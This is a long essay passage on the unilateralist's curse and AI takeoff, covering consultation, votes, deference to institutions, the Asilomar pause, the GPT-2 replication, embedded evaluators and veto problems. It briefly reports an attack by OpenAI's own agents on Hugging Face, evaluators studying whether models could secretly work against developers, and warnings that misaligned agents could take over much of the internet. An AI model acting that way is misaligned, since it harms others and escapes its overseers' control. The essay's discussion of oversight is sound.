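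People may also hold back out of patience rather than disapproval. Someone who expects a ten-year window will wait even if the step looks moderately good, so their silence is weaker evidence about its value. In the earlier model of waiting, such a person acts at once only on an estimate above 1.17. Their silence reduces the odds that V is +1 rather than −1 by a factor of about 1.7, compared with about 5 for someone who would act on any positive estimate. But the actor still has to consider why patient people expect more time before dismissing their silence.

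An actor who is sure of a deadline may conclude that the others are blind to it. This can be reasonable, and even a small suspicion of a shared blind spot has a large effect. Suppose the actor thinks there is a 1% chance that the other fourteen share a blind spot and would have held back however good the step was. Otherwise, they judge independently and are each right 75% of the time. After all fourteen hold back, the actor should be about 52% confident that the step is good. Without that suspicion, the actor's confidence should be less than one in a million. Fourteen independent judges would all reject even a harmful step only about 2% of the time, so their complete agreement suggests a common cause.

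An actor can therefore easily avoid correcting itself while truthfully saying that it considered everyone's silence and found an innocent explanation. But its own view could also come from a shared mistake, such as a forecast that is popular among its friends. If that forecast is its reason both for taking the step and for thinking everyone else is blind, the actor has relied on one uncertain belief twice. It should therefore estimate how likely the others are to have a blind spot before it knows how they have reacted. It must also count their refusal as evidence against the step if it would have counted their support as evidence for it.

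An actor can learn most from the inaction of people who expect takeoff just as soon, have the same access and have considered the same step. Because they share the actor's timeline, they must have another reason for holding back. They may be afraid of prison, or they may think the step would fail or make things worse. An actor who knows such a person can often find out which by asking.

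## Consultation, votes and deference to institutions

An actor who can talk to the others able to take a step can ask why they have held back. Together they can also use remedies that nobody can apply alone, such as pooling evidence or holding a vote. These take time, however, and an actor who expects an imminent takeoff thinks time is short.

### Sharing evidence

Actors can begin by sharing what they know. In the earlier model, five actors who averaged their estimates would take a harmful step with V at −1 about 1% of the time, compared with 58% if each acted on its own estimate.

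Bostrom and colleagues see several obstacles to consultation: communication can be slow and difficult, and the actors may not be able to identify one another. Sometimes the disputed step is itself a disclosure, so discussing the evidence fully would mean revealing some of the information in dispute. Anthropic faced a version of this problem over its redactions to METR's report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that full disclosure might show others how to go faster.

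Even full disclosure may not bring agreement. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly disagree. Each treats the other's probability as evidence and revises their own until the two match. The proof requires these probabilities to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the result applies to most real disputes, mainly because people rarely start from the same beliefs.

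*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, supports that doubt. The researchers brought together 11 people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The participants read, made forecasts and debated for eight weeks in 2023. The worried group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

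Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each side came to understand the other's arguments. The two sides expected fairly similar developments over the next few years but disagreed about the longer run and about how much evidence a claim of unprecedented change requires. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would bring the groups closer by 2030. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, but learning the answer would have narrowed the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

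The study was small, and its organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly. The participants had no joint decision to make, and people who disagree about a probability can still agree that a particular act of sabotage would be foolish.

New facts can change minds more than debate does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below the rough doubling that METR inferred from the company's internal data. An actor may therefore learn more by asking others for facts it lacks than by repeating familiar arguments.

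### Deferring in action but not in belief

Actors who still disagree can agree on who decides and then follow that decision. Bostrom and colleagues call this moral deference and summarize it as "comply in action, defy in thought". For example, a scientist who believes that colleagues are wrong to keep a discovery secret can hold that opinion and continue to argue for it, but does not publish. Epistemic deference would require the scientist to adopt the colleagues' opinion. Under moral deference, dissenters keep their own opinions, so they can still contribute independent judgment to the next decision.

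Bostrom and colleagues show how little is needed to lift the curse by imagining a rule that only the tallest person able to take a step may decide whether to take it. When V is −1, a harmful step happens 16% of the time under this rule, however many people could have taken it, because height is unrelated to optimism. But the rule ignores what everyone else knows, and hardly anyone would accept it.

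A more realistic norm is to obey existing laws, customs and institutions wherever general obedience would stop actors from taking unilateral initiatives too often. This works only if all the actors recognise an institution that covers the action in question. In the early 2000s, after two published studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such dangers and seek outside advice. The procedures had no legal force, but they made it harder for one optimistic editor to publish a risky paper on their own judgment alone.

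This norm can work quickly because nobody has to organise anything, but it works least well across borders. If every actor obeys only its own national law, the decision passes to governments, and the government that judges the step most favourably is the most likely to permit it. A country whose leaders expect a takeoff within months could authorise a step that every other country forbids.

If no suitable institution exists, the actors can hold a majority vote, provided they can find one another, agree on the question and accept the result. The outcome then depends on the middle estimate, so a single extreme forecast has little influence. Voting is a weaker safeguard when the voters share a mistaken forecast.

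A vote protects the group only if the losers comply. If one of five independent actors intends to go ahead whenever its own estimate is positive, whatever the vote, the chance of the harmful step rises from 3% to about 17%. The person who expects the earliest takeoff has the strongest motive to defy the vote, since they may think complying means giving up the last chance to prevent a disaster.

Actors who can't communicate can imagine the vote instead, each taking the step only if it judges that a majority of those able to take it would approve. If five actors predict one another's views perfectly, the harmful step again happens 3% of the time. The figure returns to 58% if each assumes the others agree with it, and is about 20% if each predicts the vote by giving equal weight to its own estimate and the group's true median. Bostrom and colleagues likewise expect imperfect predictions to help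 somewhat, provided optimistic actors realise they are unusually optimistic.

This norm concerns how the others would vote with their current opinions. An actor in a hurry can easily misuse it by predicting how they would vote after hearing the actor's warnings about takeoff. That prediction assumes the actor's case is convincing, which the others often dispute.

### Who should vote

The votes described so far include only people able to take the step. Bostrom and colleagues see a practical advantage in this, because such people are often fairly easy to identify. But limiting the vote to them can also skew the result, since they may favour the step more than other informed people do.

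Suppose 84% of informed people correctly see that a step would do harm and 16% favour it. If everyone in favour gains the means to take the step, but only one in ten opponents does, about 65% of those able to act will favour it. In a majority vote, this group would approve a step that most informed people reject. These numbers are invented, but the same selection could occur among people who seek jobs with access to powerful models because they expect a takeoff.

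One alternative is to include everyone competent to judge the step. This would add knowledgeable people who never wanted the power to act. But someone has to decide who is competent, and on takeoff the best-informed people often work for the companies whose conduct is in question. Another is to include everyone the step would affect. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a project that two of the three actors able to carry it out support, while almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. A wider electorate can also favour action. When Daniel Ellsberg considered leaking the Pentagon Papers, for example, outsiders might have supported the leak.

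There is also a case for excluding some actors from a vote even though they are able to act alone. If four of five nations agree to be bound by a vote on cooling the planet, and the fifth wants to take part but will go ahead with cooling whatever the result, the fifth would influence the others without giving up anything. Excluding it would be fairer and might encourage it to accept the rule, but it could still act.

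Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open. The answer may depend partly on what people disagree about. Competence matters most for questions of fact, such as whether sabotage would delay a rival or start a war. But when people disagree about which risks are worth taking, expertise gives no one a special right to decide for those who would bear them. Most drastic steps on AI raise both kinds of question, so a vote among engineers could settle only the factual part.

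### The pause in genetic engineering

Biologists managed a collective decision of this kind in the 1970s. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan and telephoned him to object. Berg consulted more colleagues and put off the experiment. Within two years, new methods had made it much easier to join DNA from different species, and many laboratories could make this "recombinant DNA".

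In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to wait until they understood the dangers better before giving bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from animal viruses. The signers could not enforce this moratorium, but according to Bostrom and colleagues it held until February 1975, when scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to settle what should replace it.

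The conference drew about 140 people, mostly scientists, along with some lawyers, officials and journalists. They disagreed at first. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium. The participants eventually let most research resume, with stricter precautions for experiments they estimated to be more dangerous. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. A few experiments remained off limits, and the American government issued formal guidelines the next year.

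Conditions for the pause were unusually favourable. The experiments required rare skills, the scientists largely knew one another, and those who waited lost months of work but not a lead in a race for military or commercial power. Berg also had more than three years between Pollack's call and the conference. An actor who expects a takeoff within a year would have to start at the equivalent of the 1974 letter, which came seven months before the conference.

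The voters at Asilomar were mainly people able to do the research or competent to judge it. The organisers largely left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and the people living near the laboratories had no say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier work at local universities and asked a panel of residents to study it. These laypeople had time to question the experts and came to a similar conclusion, recommending that the work go ahead under slightly stricter rules than the government's.

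Later experience suggested that the research was less dangerous than the scientists had feared, so Asilomar is weak evidence that their restraint prevented a disaster. It is still good evidence that capable people can hold back together.

### A student's copy of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published a small version but withheld the full model, which had about 1.5 billion parameters, for fear that people would use it for spam and false news. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that the delay would give the field more time to discuss the implications.

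Connor Leahy, a student who disagreed with this decision, built his own copy. The forum post *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, which borrows the title of one of Leahy's essays, describes how he used free computing power from Google, about 200 hours of work and 600 to 800 euros. He planned to publish the copy on 1 July. OpenAI could no longer keep a model of that size from the public by withholding its own, because Leahy alone could decide to release his.

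Before acting, Leahy explained his reasons in an 11,000-word essay and invited readers to change his mind. Many, perhaps most, of those who replied supported him. Three OpenAI employees, including Jack Clark, spoke with him for about an hour. He learned that the company had debated the decision more thoroughly than its announcement suggested, but the conversation didn't persuade him to hold back.

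Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, then argued to Leahy that, whatever the risk from GPT-2, someone would eventually build a dangerous system, and by then researchers would need a habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. Six days after his first essay, Leahy announced that he would not release the model, though he still stood by most of what he had written. A vote among those who had written to him might well have approved the release, so he was not simply obeying a majority.

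The case is weaker evidence for consultation than it first seems. Leahy's copy performed worse than even the small version OpenAI had already published, so he gave up little. One commenter on the forum post suspected that embarrassment about the copy and attention from prestigious people had influenced him. The post's author replied that the friendly conversation with OpenAI had not changed his decision, but the later argument about norms had. Another commenter thought Leahy should have approached OpenAI privately before setting a public deadline, but Shlegeris confirmed he would not have spoken to Leahy if the plan had stayed private.

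Others besides Leahy were also able to act. In August 2019, OpenAI reported in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. OpenAI found such conversations difficult because they touched on proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to contact. Later that month, two Brown University researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size copy. OpenAI released the original that November, describing this in *GPT-2 1.5B release* as the last stage of its existing plan.

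Consultation therefore changed one actor's decision and perhaps delayed the outcome by a few months. The fears may also have been premature. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) noted that by then anyone could train a model comparable to GPT-2 for about $20. He quoted Clark's comparison with financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

### Arrangements that could work in time

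How long actors should consult depends on how long they expect the window for action to last. Suppose a step is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and has no effect once the window has closed. Five actors with independent errors then do better on average by voting than by acting separately, as long as the vote takes less than about 80% of the window's average length, or ten weeks if they expect the window to last three months. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, a vote corrects fewer mistakes and the limit falls to about 30%, or four weeks.

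Judging by these figures, which are only illustrative, even people who expect a takeoff very soon can usually spend a few days consulting others. An actor who says there is no time to ask anyone must believe that the opportunity to act will probably be gone within days, or that asking would alert someone who could take it away.

Actors can save time by deciding beforehand what would justify a step. In an if-then commitment, an AI company promises to take certain precautions if its models reach a certain dangerous capability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared these commitments to a rough first version of a software product, because they were often vague and poorly justified, but companies could try them and improve them faster than research alone would allow. This flexibility is a weakness in a crisis, because a company can also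 rewrite a commitment just before keeping it would require a sacrifice.

Someone also has to decide whether events have met the condition, and two careful readers could apply the same written trigger and reach different conclusions. After METR's November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

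*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause certain work if a model fails, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The arrangement could rely on public pressure alone, on an agreement among developers or on the law. In one version, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, and all of them pause if any model fails. This would prevent the most optimistic developer from judging its own model, but one mistaken test could make them all pause.

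Individuals could prepare similarly. An employee who might one day consider a leak could choose two or three advisers now, including someone who doubts that takeoff is near, and promise not to act until they have answered. Leahy found his most persuasive adviser only because he had announced his plan publicly, and such an announcement would be dangerous for someone holding a truly powerful model.

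The law protects some employees who report their fears. Since January 2026, California has barred developers of frontier models from punishing employees who work on safety risks if they report a substantial danger of catastrophe. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. In the European Union, existing whistleblower protections have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

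Such a report is a much smaller step than a leak, because it leaves the final decision to someone else and does not give a dangerous model to strangers. But many employees fall outside the Californian definition, and the law does not list outside evaluators as recipients, even though they may understand a technical warning better than an official would. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's own agents on the company Hugging Face. The stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information with outside collaborators. Mowshowitz does not judge whether the firings were fair, but he thinks they could discourage others from talking to evaluators.

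### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine models during and after training. Amodei cited the precedent of bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the plan.

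Such evaluators would address both the curse and the race. A worried employee could consult an informed outsider, and a company could learn from a trusted source whether its rival was holding back. But the evaluators would only examine and report, so the company would still decide whether to train or release a model.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator within a week of the essay, and METR's staff had begun work at Anthropic by 15 October, about a month after the essay. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings but could require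 narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had narrower access and needed permission to publish.

OpenAI took about two months and offered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are temporary, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The three fired researchers see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge.

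A month or two is faster than most legislation, and it may be fast enough, since Amodei warned that a misaligned group of AI agents could take over much of the internet after another 6 to 12 months. But the companies acted quickly partly because they could set the terms themselves.

### From a joint letter to a joint decision

Employees can also press for restraint together. In July, staff at several frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for preparations that would make it possible to slow AI development deliberately. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists signers including Amodei, his co-founders Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, and Joshua Achiam, who had led an OpenAI team concerned with the company's mission. Anthropic endorsed the letter.

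Those who signed the letter disclosed their opinion, exposed it to criticism and left the decision to others, which is very different from sabotaging a training run or leaving with a copy of a model. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the debate that followed was about when slowing down would be wise, and that news of the Hugging Face attack made many participants more worried. But a letter can't show how many colleagues chose not to sign, and the signers may share the same mistaken forecast.

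Since then, leaders have agreed more readily on the aim than on how to achieve it. Altman supported pacing in September, and later that month the main American developers signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In November Amodei outlined legislation that would require embedded evaluators and limit the speed of automated AI research. None of this is yet a joint decision to slow down, and Amodei has acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

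Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, prefers that each company decide for itself. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes him saying that a company that isn't confident in the safety of its product shouldn't release it. This is good advice for a company with doubts, but it leaves the decision to whichever company has the fewest doubts, which is how the curse arises.

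### Slow, captured or uninformed institutions

People who expect an imminent takeoff often object that institutions cannot act in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He proposes starting with voluntary measures by companies while lawmakers work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that companies should set standards together in the meantime, with embedded evaluators checking that they follow them.

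Voluntary arrangements are faster, but the companies under scrutiny can more easily come to control them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported in October that both had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic would pay directly for Accenture's evaluation and that the two companies already had a joint business group. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the field had no standards for access or reporting and no settled system of funding.

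Some remedies are fairly simple. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should own no shares in the company. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Capturing one regulator would then be less useful, because state governments and courts could still act.

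An independent institution may still know too little to make a good decision. Governments, for example, have less access to unreleased models than the companies do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that outside assessors estimate how much danger each company is creating and that the government enforce a maximum, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. This would let informed people judge the facts while a public body decided how much risk to allow. But nobody yet knows how to measure such a risk reliably, and the AI Futures Project warns that its preferred system would need more preparation than simpler limits. If takeoff is as close as the group's forecasts imply, governments may have to use the simpler limits first.

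## When deference blocks a step that was needed

Every remedy for the curse makes it harder for one actor to go ahead alone. A remedy that requires everyone's agreement creates the opposite problem, called the veto problem, because the most pessimistic member then decides for the group. With five independent actors and a good step (V = +1), at least one will wrongly judge the step harmful 58% of the time, so the group won't take it.

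### The most pessimistic member

Bostrom and colleagues treat blocking as part of the curse because the mathematics is the same "with merely the sign reversed". An actor is as likely to mistake a step worth +1 for a harmful one as to mistake a step worth −1 for a good one, so the earlier figures for reckless action also apply to excessive restraint. If ten actors must all agree, at least one will block the good step 82% of the time. With twenty actors, this rises to 97%.

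In the earlier example of ten possible steps, five worth +1 and five worth −1, the net gain was 2.1 when any one of five actors could take each step. If all five must agree, the group takes about two good steps and no bad ones, for the same net gain. A majority vote would bring a net gain of 4.7.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Norse god Baldr. The goddess of the underworld promised to release him if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed there. A single party can likewise block a treaty that every signatory must ratify, or a committee meeting that every member must attend.

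Their main modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto any resolution that isn't procedural. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the UN. More recently, the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on the conflict in Syria. Some of these vetoes presumably protected national interests, but governments often defend them as good for everyone. When the United States vetoed a draft condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks. If that was its real reason, its own estimate of the resolution's effects was enough to block it. A treaty on AI with the same rule would let any one of the five governments protect a project that the other four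 thought dangerous.

A member with a veto can apply the earlier private correction in reverse by raising its estimate of the benefit, as Armstrong points out. If four actors each hold a veto and use it only when their estimates are below −1, the chance that they block a step worth +1 falls from 50% to 9%.

### How many approvals to require

A group can choose a rule between the two extremes. The illustrative table below shows how often five independent judges make each kind of mistake, depending on how many must approve.

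| Approvals required | Harmful step (V = −1) passes | Good step (V = +1) fails |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58% | under 0.1% |
| Two | 18% | 0.3% |
| Three | 3% | 3% |
| Four | 0.3% | 18% |
| Five | under 0.1% | 58% |

Three approvals work best if the two mistakes are equally costly and good and harmful steps are equally common. If wrongly approving a step costs more than wrongly rejecting one, the group should require more approvals. With k approvals from n judges, each of whom is wrong with probability p, the odds that the step is good are

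((1 − p)/p)^(2k − n)

The group should go ahead only if the odds that the step is good exceed the loss from a harmful step divided by the gain from a good one. Here p is 16%, so three approvals out of five give odds of 5.3 to 1, and four give odds of 149 to 1. Three approvals are enough until the loss is 5.3 times the gain, and four until it is 149 times the gain. Even if the loss and gain are equal, the group should require four approvals when harmful proposals are nine times as common as good ones.

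*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves a more general version of this result. For a committee of any fixed size, the best number of approvals to require never falls as wrong approvals become more harmful. The paper also shows that when members' errors are almost perfectly correlated, every rule gives nearly the same result as a single judge. A shared forecast therefore weakens both the curse and the veto problem. If the correlation is 0.5, five actors who must all agree block the good step 41% of the time, compared with 58% if their errors are independent.

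Under the same formula, the group should let any single member act alone if missing a good step would be more than 149 times as bad as taking a harmful one. Someone who thinks a drastic step could save humanity may believe the difference is this large, but the group would need to agree on the stakes before using them to justify such a permissive rule.

An actor can also create a veto by accident when it asks for advice. Suppose it decides to drop the step if at least three people object. With V at +1, it will drop the step about 20% of the time if it asks ten people, and almost always if it asks a hundred, because about sixteen of them will object. It needs to consider what share of the people it asked object.

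Under a unanimity rule, a member with a mild doubt must either hide it or block the step. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *The Superiority of Majority Rules with Veto Power*, show that a group can usually do better if it decides by majority but lets any member cast a separate veto. A doubtful member can then vote against the step and still let the majority decide. According to *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024), the argument applies when members sometimes have private reasons to oppose one option, as governments on the Security Council do.

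In an illustrative version, each of the five judges votes on the step but vetoes it only if they estimate its value below −1. The good step then fails 13% of the time, compared with 58% under unanimity, and the harmful one passes 0.6% of the time. This depends on the judges saving the veto for serious harm. If they vetoed every step they disliked, the group would again need unanimity.

One dissenter should sometimes prevail. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) argues that unanimity isn't always an inferior rule. Unanimity puts all the weight on the most negative evidence any member has, so it can work well if strongly negative evidence is very reliable. If four engineers think a bridge looks sound and the fifth has found a crack, the group should listen to the fifth. Few people considering a drastic step on AI will have evidence as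 clear as a crack, but an employee who knows that a planned act of sabotage would disable a hospital's computers should be able to stop it alone.

### The pull towards doing nothing

A veto blocks more action if members are reluctant to act even when they expect more good than harm. Psychologists have found such a reluctance and call it omission bias or inaction bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from not acting.

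Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students about an imaginary disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent it completely, but its side effects would kill some children, not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students stated the highest death rate from side effects that the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Any rate below 10 per 10,000 would save lives overall, yet 23% of the students would tolerate no deaths, and another 57% chose a limit between 1 and 8. Only 9% would accept 9 or more. When the researchers said that the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, 47% accepted a rate of 9. Many students therefore seem to have cared about who caused a death as well as how many children died.

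Ritov and Baron also cite a real debate about whether to seed hurricanes to weaken them. Some people argued against seeding even if it would reduce the total damage, because different people would be harmed and the officials who ordered the seeding would be responsible for that harm. A government deciding whether to interfere with another country's AI project could face the same objection.

The bias also appears when nobody's life is at stake. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) describes a tennis player who wants his opponent to eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another he stays silent while the opponent orders it. Of 57 participants, 65% judged the silence less immoral. In a second story, 68% judged it less immoral for a witness to withhold the truth from the police than to lie to them.

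The effect was weaker when participants made decisions themselves. In another experiment, an infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and the treatment had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. Participants preferred to do nothing in 13% of the comparisons. When Spranca and colleagues swapped the two risks, participants preferred the more dangerous treatment in only 2%.

Critics have questioned how general the bias is. Connolly and Reb's *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* disputes how researchers had interpreted parents' reluctance to vaccinate. Others suspected that the effect might disappear if each participant saw only one version of a story and so could not compare acting with not acting. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) tested this in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* by repeating the tennis and witness experiment online with 313 people, showing each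 person only one ending per story. Participants still judged harmful actions more immoral than harmful inaction, by a little under half a standard deviation.

In *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 21 samples and found an average effect of about the same size. The uncertainty range was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77 standard deviations, and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions. The bias therefore seems real, but these results don't show that most people would reject a step they believed to be good.

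Under a unanimity rule, though, a reluctant minority is enough to block a step. For example, if each of five members independently has a 13% chance of rejecting a clearly good step just because they dislike acting, at least one will reject it about half the time, but a majority will do so only about 2% of the time.

People who decide whether to take drastic steps may not share this reluctance. Ritov and Baron note that most participants in these experiments showed no bias, and that people in positions of responsibility can be biased toward action. A head of government who fears blame for failing to prevent a disaster may be too ready to act, which would make a veto more useful.

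### Delay as refusal

A group can also block a step without voting against it. If the members are still deliberating when the window for action closes, the result is the same as a veto. The table shows how often a good step worth +1 fails when five independent actors decide by majority and the step has no effect after the window closes. The figures are again illustrative.

| Average window | Vote at once | Vote takes one month | Vote takes six months |
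|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3% | 31% | 87% |
| 1 year | 3% | 11% | 41% |
| 10 years | 3% | 4% | 8% |

People with different forecasts will therefore disagree about whether the same procedure is a safeguard or a veto. A six-month review does almost no harm if takeoff is ten years away, but someone who expects it in three months will regard the review as a refusal and may be tempted to ignore the procedure. If the window for acting lasts one year on average, a majority vote that takes ten months blocks as many good steps as an immediate vote that requires all five members to agree.

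A delay blocks good and harmful steps in the same proportion, unless the members learn something while they wait. If the window for acting lasts one year on average, a majority vote that takes six months lets a harmful step through 2% of the time and misses a good one 41% of the time. An immediate vote that requires four approvals lowers these rates to 0.3% and 18%. A group that wants to be more cautious and is unlikely to learn much by waiting should therefore require more approvals instead of taking more time.

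The group may wait even if it has nothing left to learn. In a second experiment, Ritov and Baron told students that all the deaths from a vaccine would occur in a small group of susceptible children, but that nobody could test whether a particular child belonged to it. The overall risk was unchanged, but twelve students became less willing to vaccinate and only two became more willing. In a follow-up with 22 students, they explained that the test worked only at birth and hadn't existed when the child was born, so the parents could never obtain the result. Eight were still less willing to vaccinate, and only one was more willing.

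A committee considering an urgent step could wait for a study that won't finish in time. Requesting the study is easier than voting no, because the person who asks for more evidence seems careful and takes no responsibility for the outcome. The members can prevent this by setting a date for the decision and asking what evidence could arrive before then. They can also agree in advance on what happens if they miss the date, such as taking the reversible part of the step while they debate the rest.

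The argument that delay amounts to refusal depends on the deadline being real. Someone who wants to escape scrutiny can claim there is no time for it, and someone who sincerely believes in a false deadline will claim the same. The group should therefore estimate how long it has to act before it debates the step, because people who favour the step have a reason to exaggerate the urgency.

### What counts as the unilateral act

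The calculations so far have treated doing nothing as a neutral starting point with a value of zero. In AI, that starting point is in dispute. Development continues unless someone stops it, so a government that sabotages a training run appears to impose its judgment on everyone else. But a developer that trains a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Each can call the other the unilateralist and ask it to defer. The same ambiguity arises when a company pauses alone. People call the pause unilateral, even though each of the company's rivals decides for itself to continue.

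Spranca and colleagues discuss the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who argued that the difference between acts and omissions is hard to define, and that the definitions that hold up have no apparent moral importance. The same behaviour can be described as either one, since staying at home is also not going out. Spranca and colleagues argue that what matters in a decision is whether another available choice would have led to a different outcome. By that standard, a government that could halt a project and lets it continue has also made a choice.

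A more useful test is to ask what one actor can bring about even if the others object. If any one of five developers can build a dangerous system, all five must hold back to prevent it, so the curse leads to too much building. If any one of five governments can destroy the computers such a project needs, the curse leads governments to stop too many projects. Both can be true at once, and the developers and governments could then spend heavily on undoing each other's work, as the players in the Bologna experiment did.

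The choice of default also changes the result of a vote. Suppose stopping a project is worth 1 more than continuing it, and five independent judges will decide. If stopping requires four approvals, the project wrongly continues 18% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the same judges and evidence if continuing requires four approvals. A simple majority of an odd number of judges treats the two sides equally.

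There can be good reasons to favour the status quo. Spranca and colleagues accept that someone might refuse to shoot one prisoner to save ten others from a dictator, because giving in would encourage more such threats. An attack on a data centre could similarly provoke retaliation and inspire imitators. These harms belong in the estimate of the attack's value, but an actor who has counted them shouldn't demand extra proof merely because an attack is an action. The actor should apply the same standard to continued development, counting the risk to people who never consented and the difficulty of reversing what the project might create.

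### Mavericks who were right

The broadest objection to deference is that refusing to defer often seems to have turned out well in the past. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that mavericks and dissidents often began what people now regard as important progress, though most of their contemporaries disapproved. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, as one of the proposed norms recommends, he would probably have kept the papers secret.

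Hornbein (2020) develops the objection in a forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. His examples include Oskar Schindler, who protected Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. He also names Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Hornbein argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, both from group loyalty and from the risk of punishments that range from losing a promotion to execution. Finding a better way of doing things is also hard. He thinks a general principle of conformity would add to these obstacles, so he wants critics of a proposed action to argue from the specific harm it might do.

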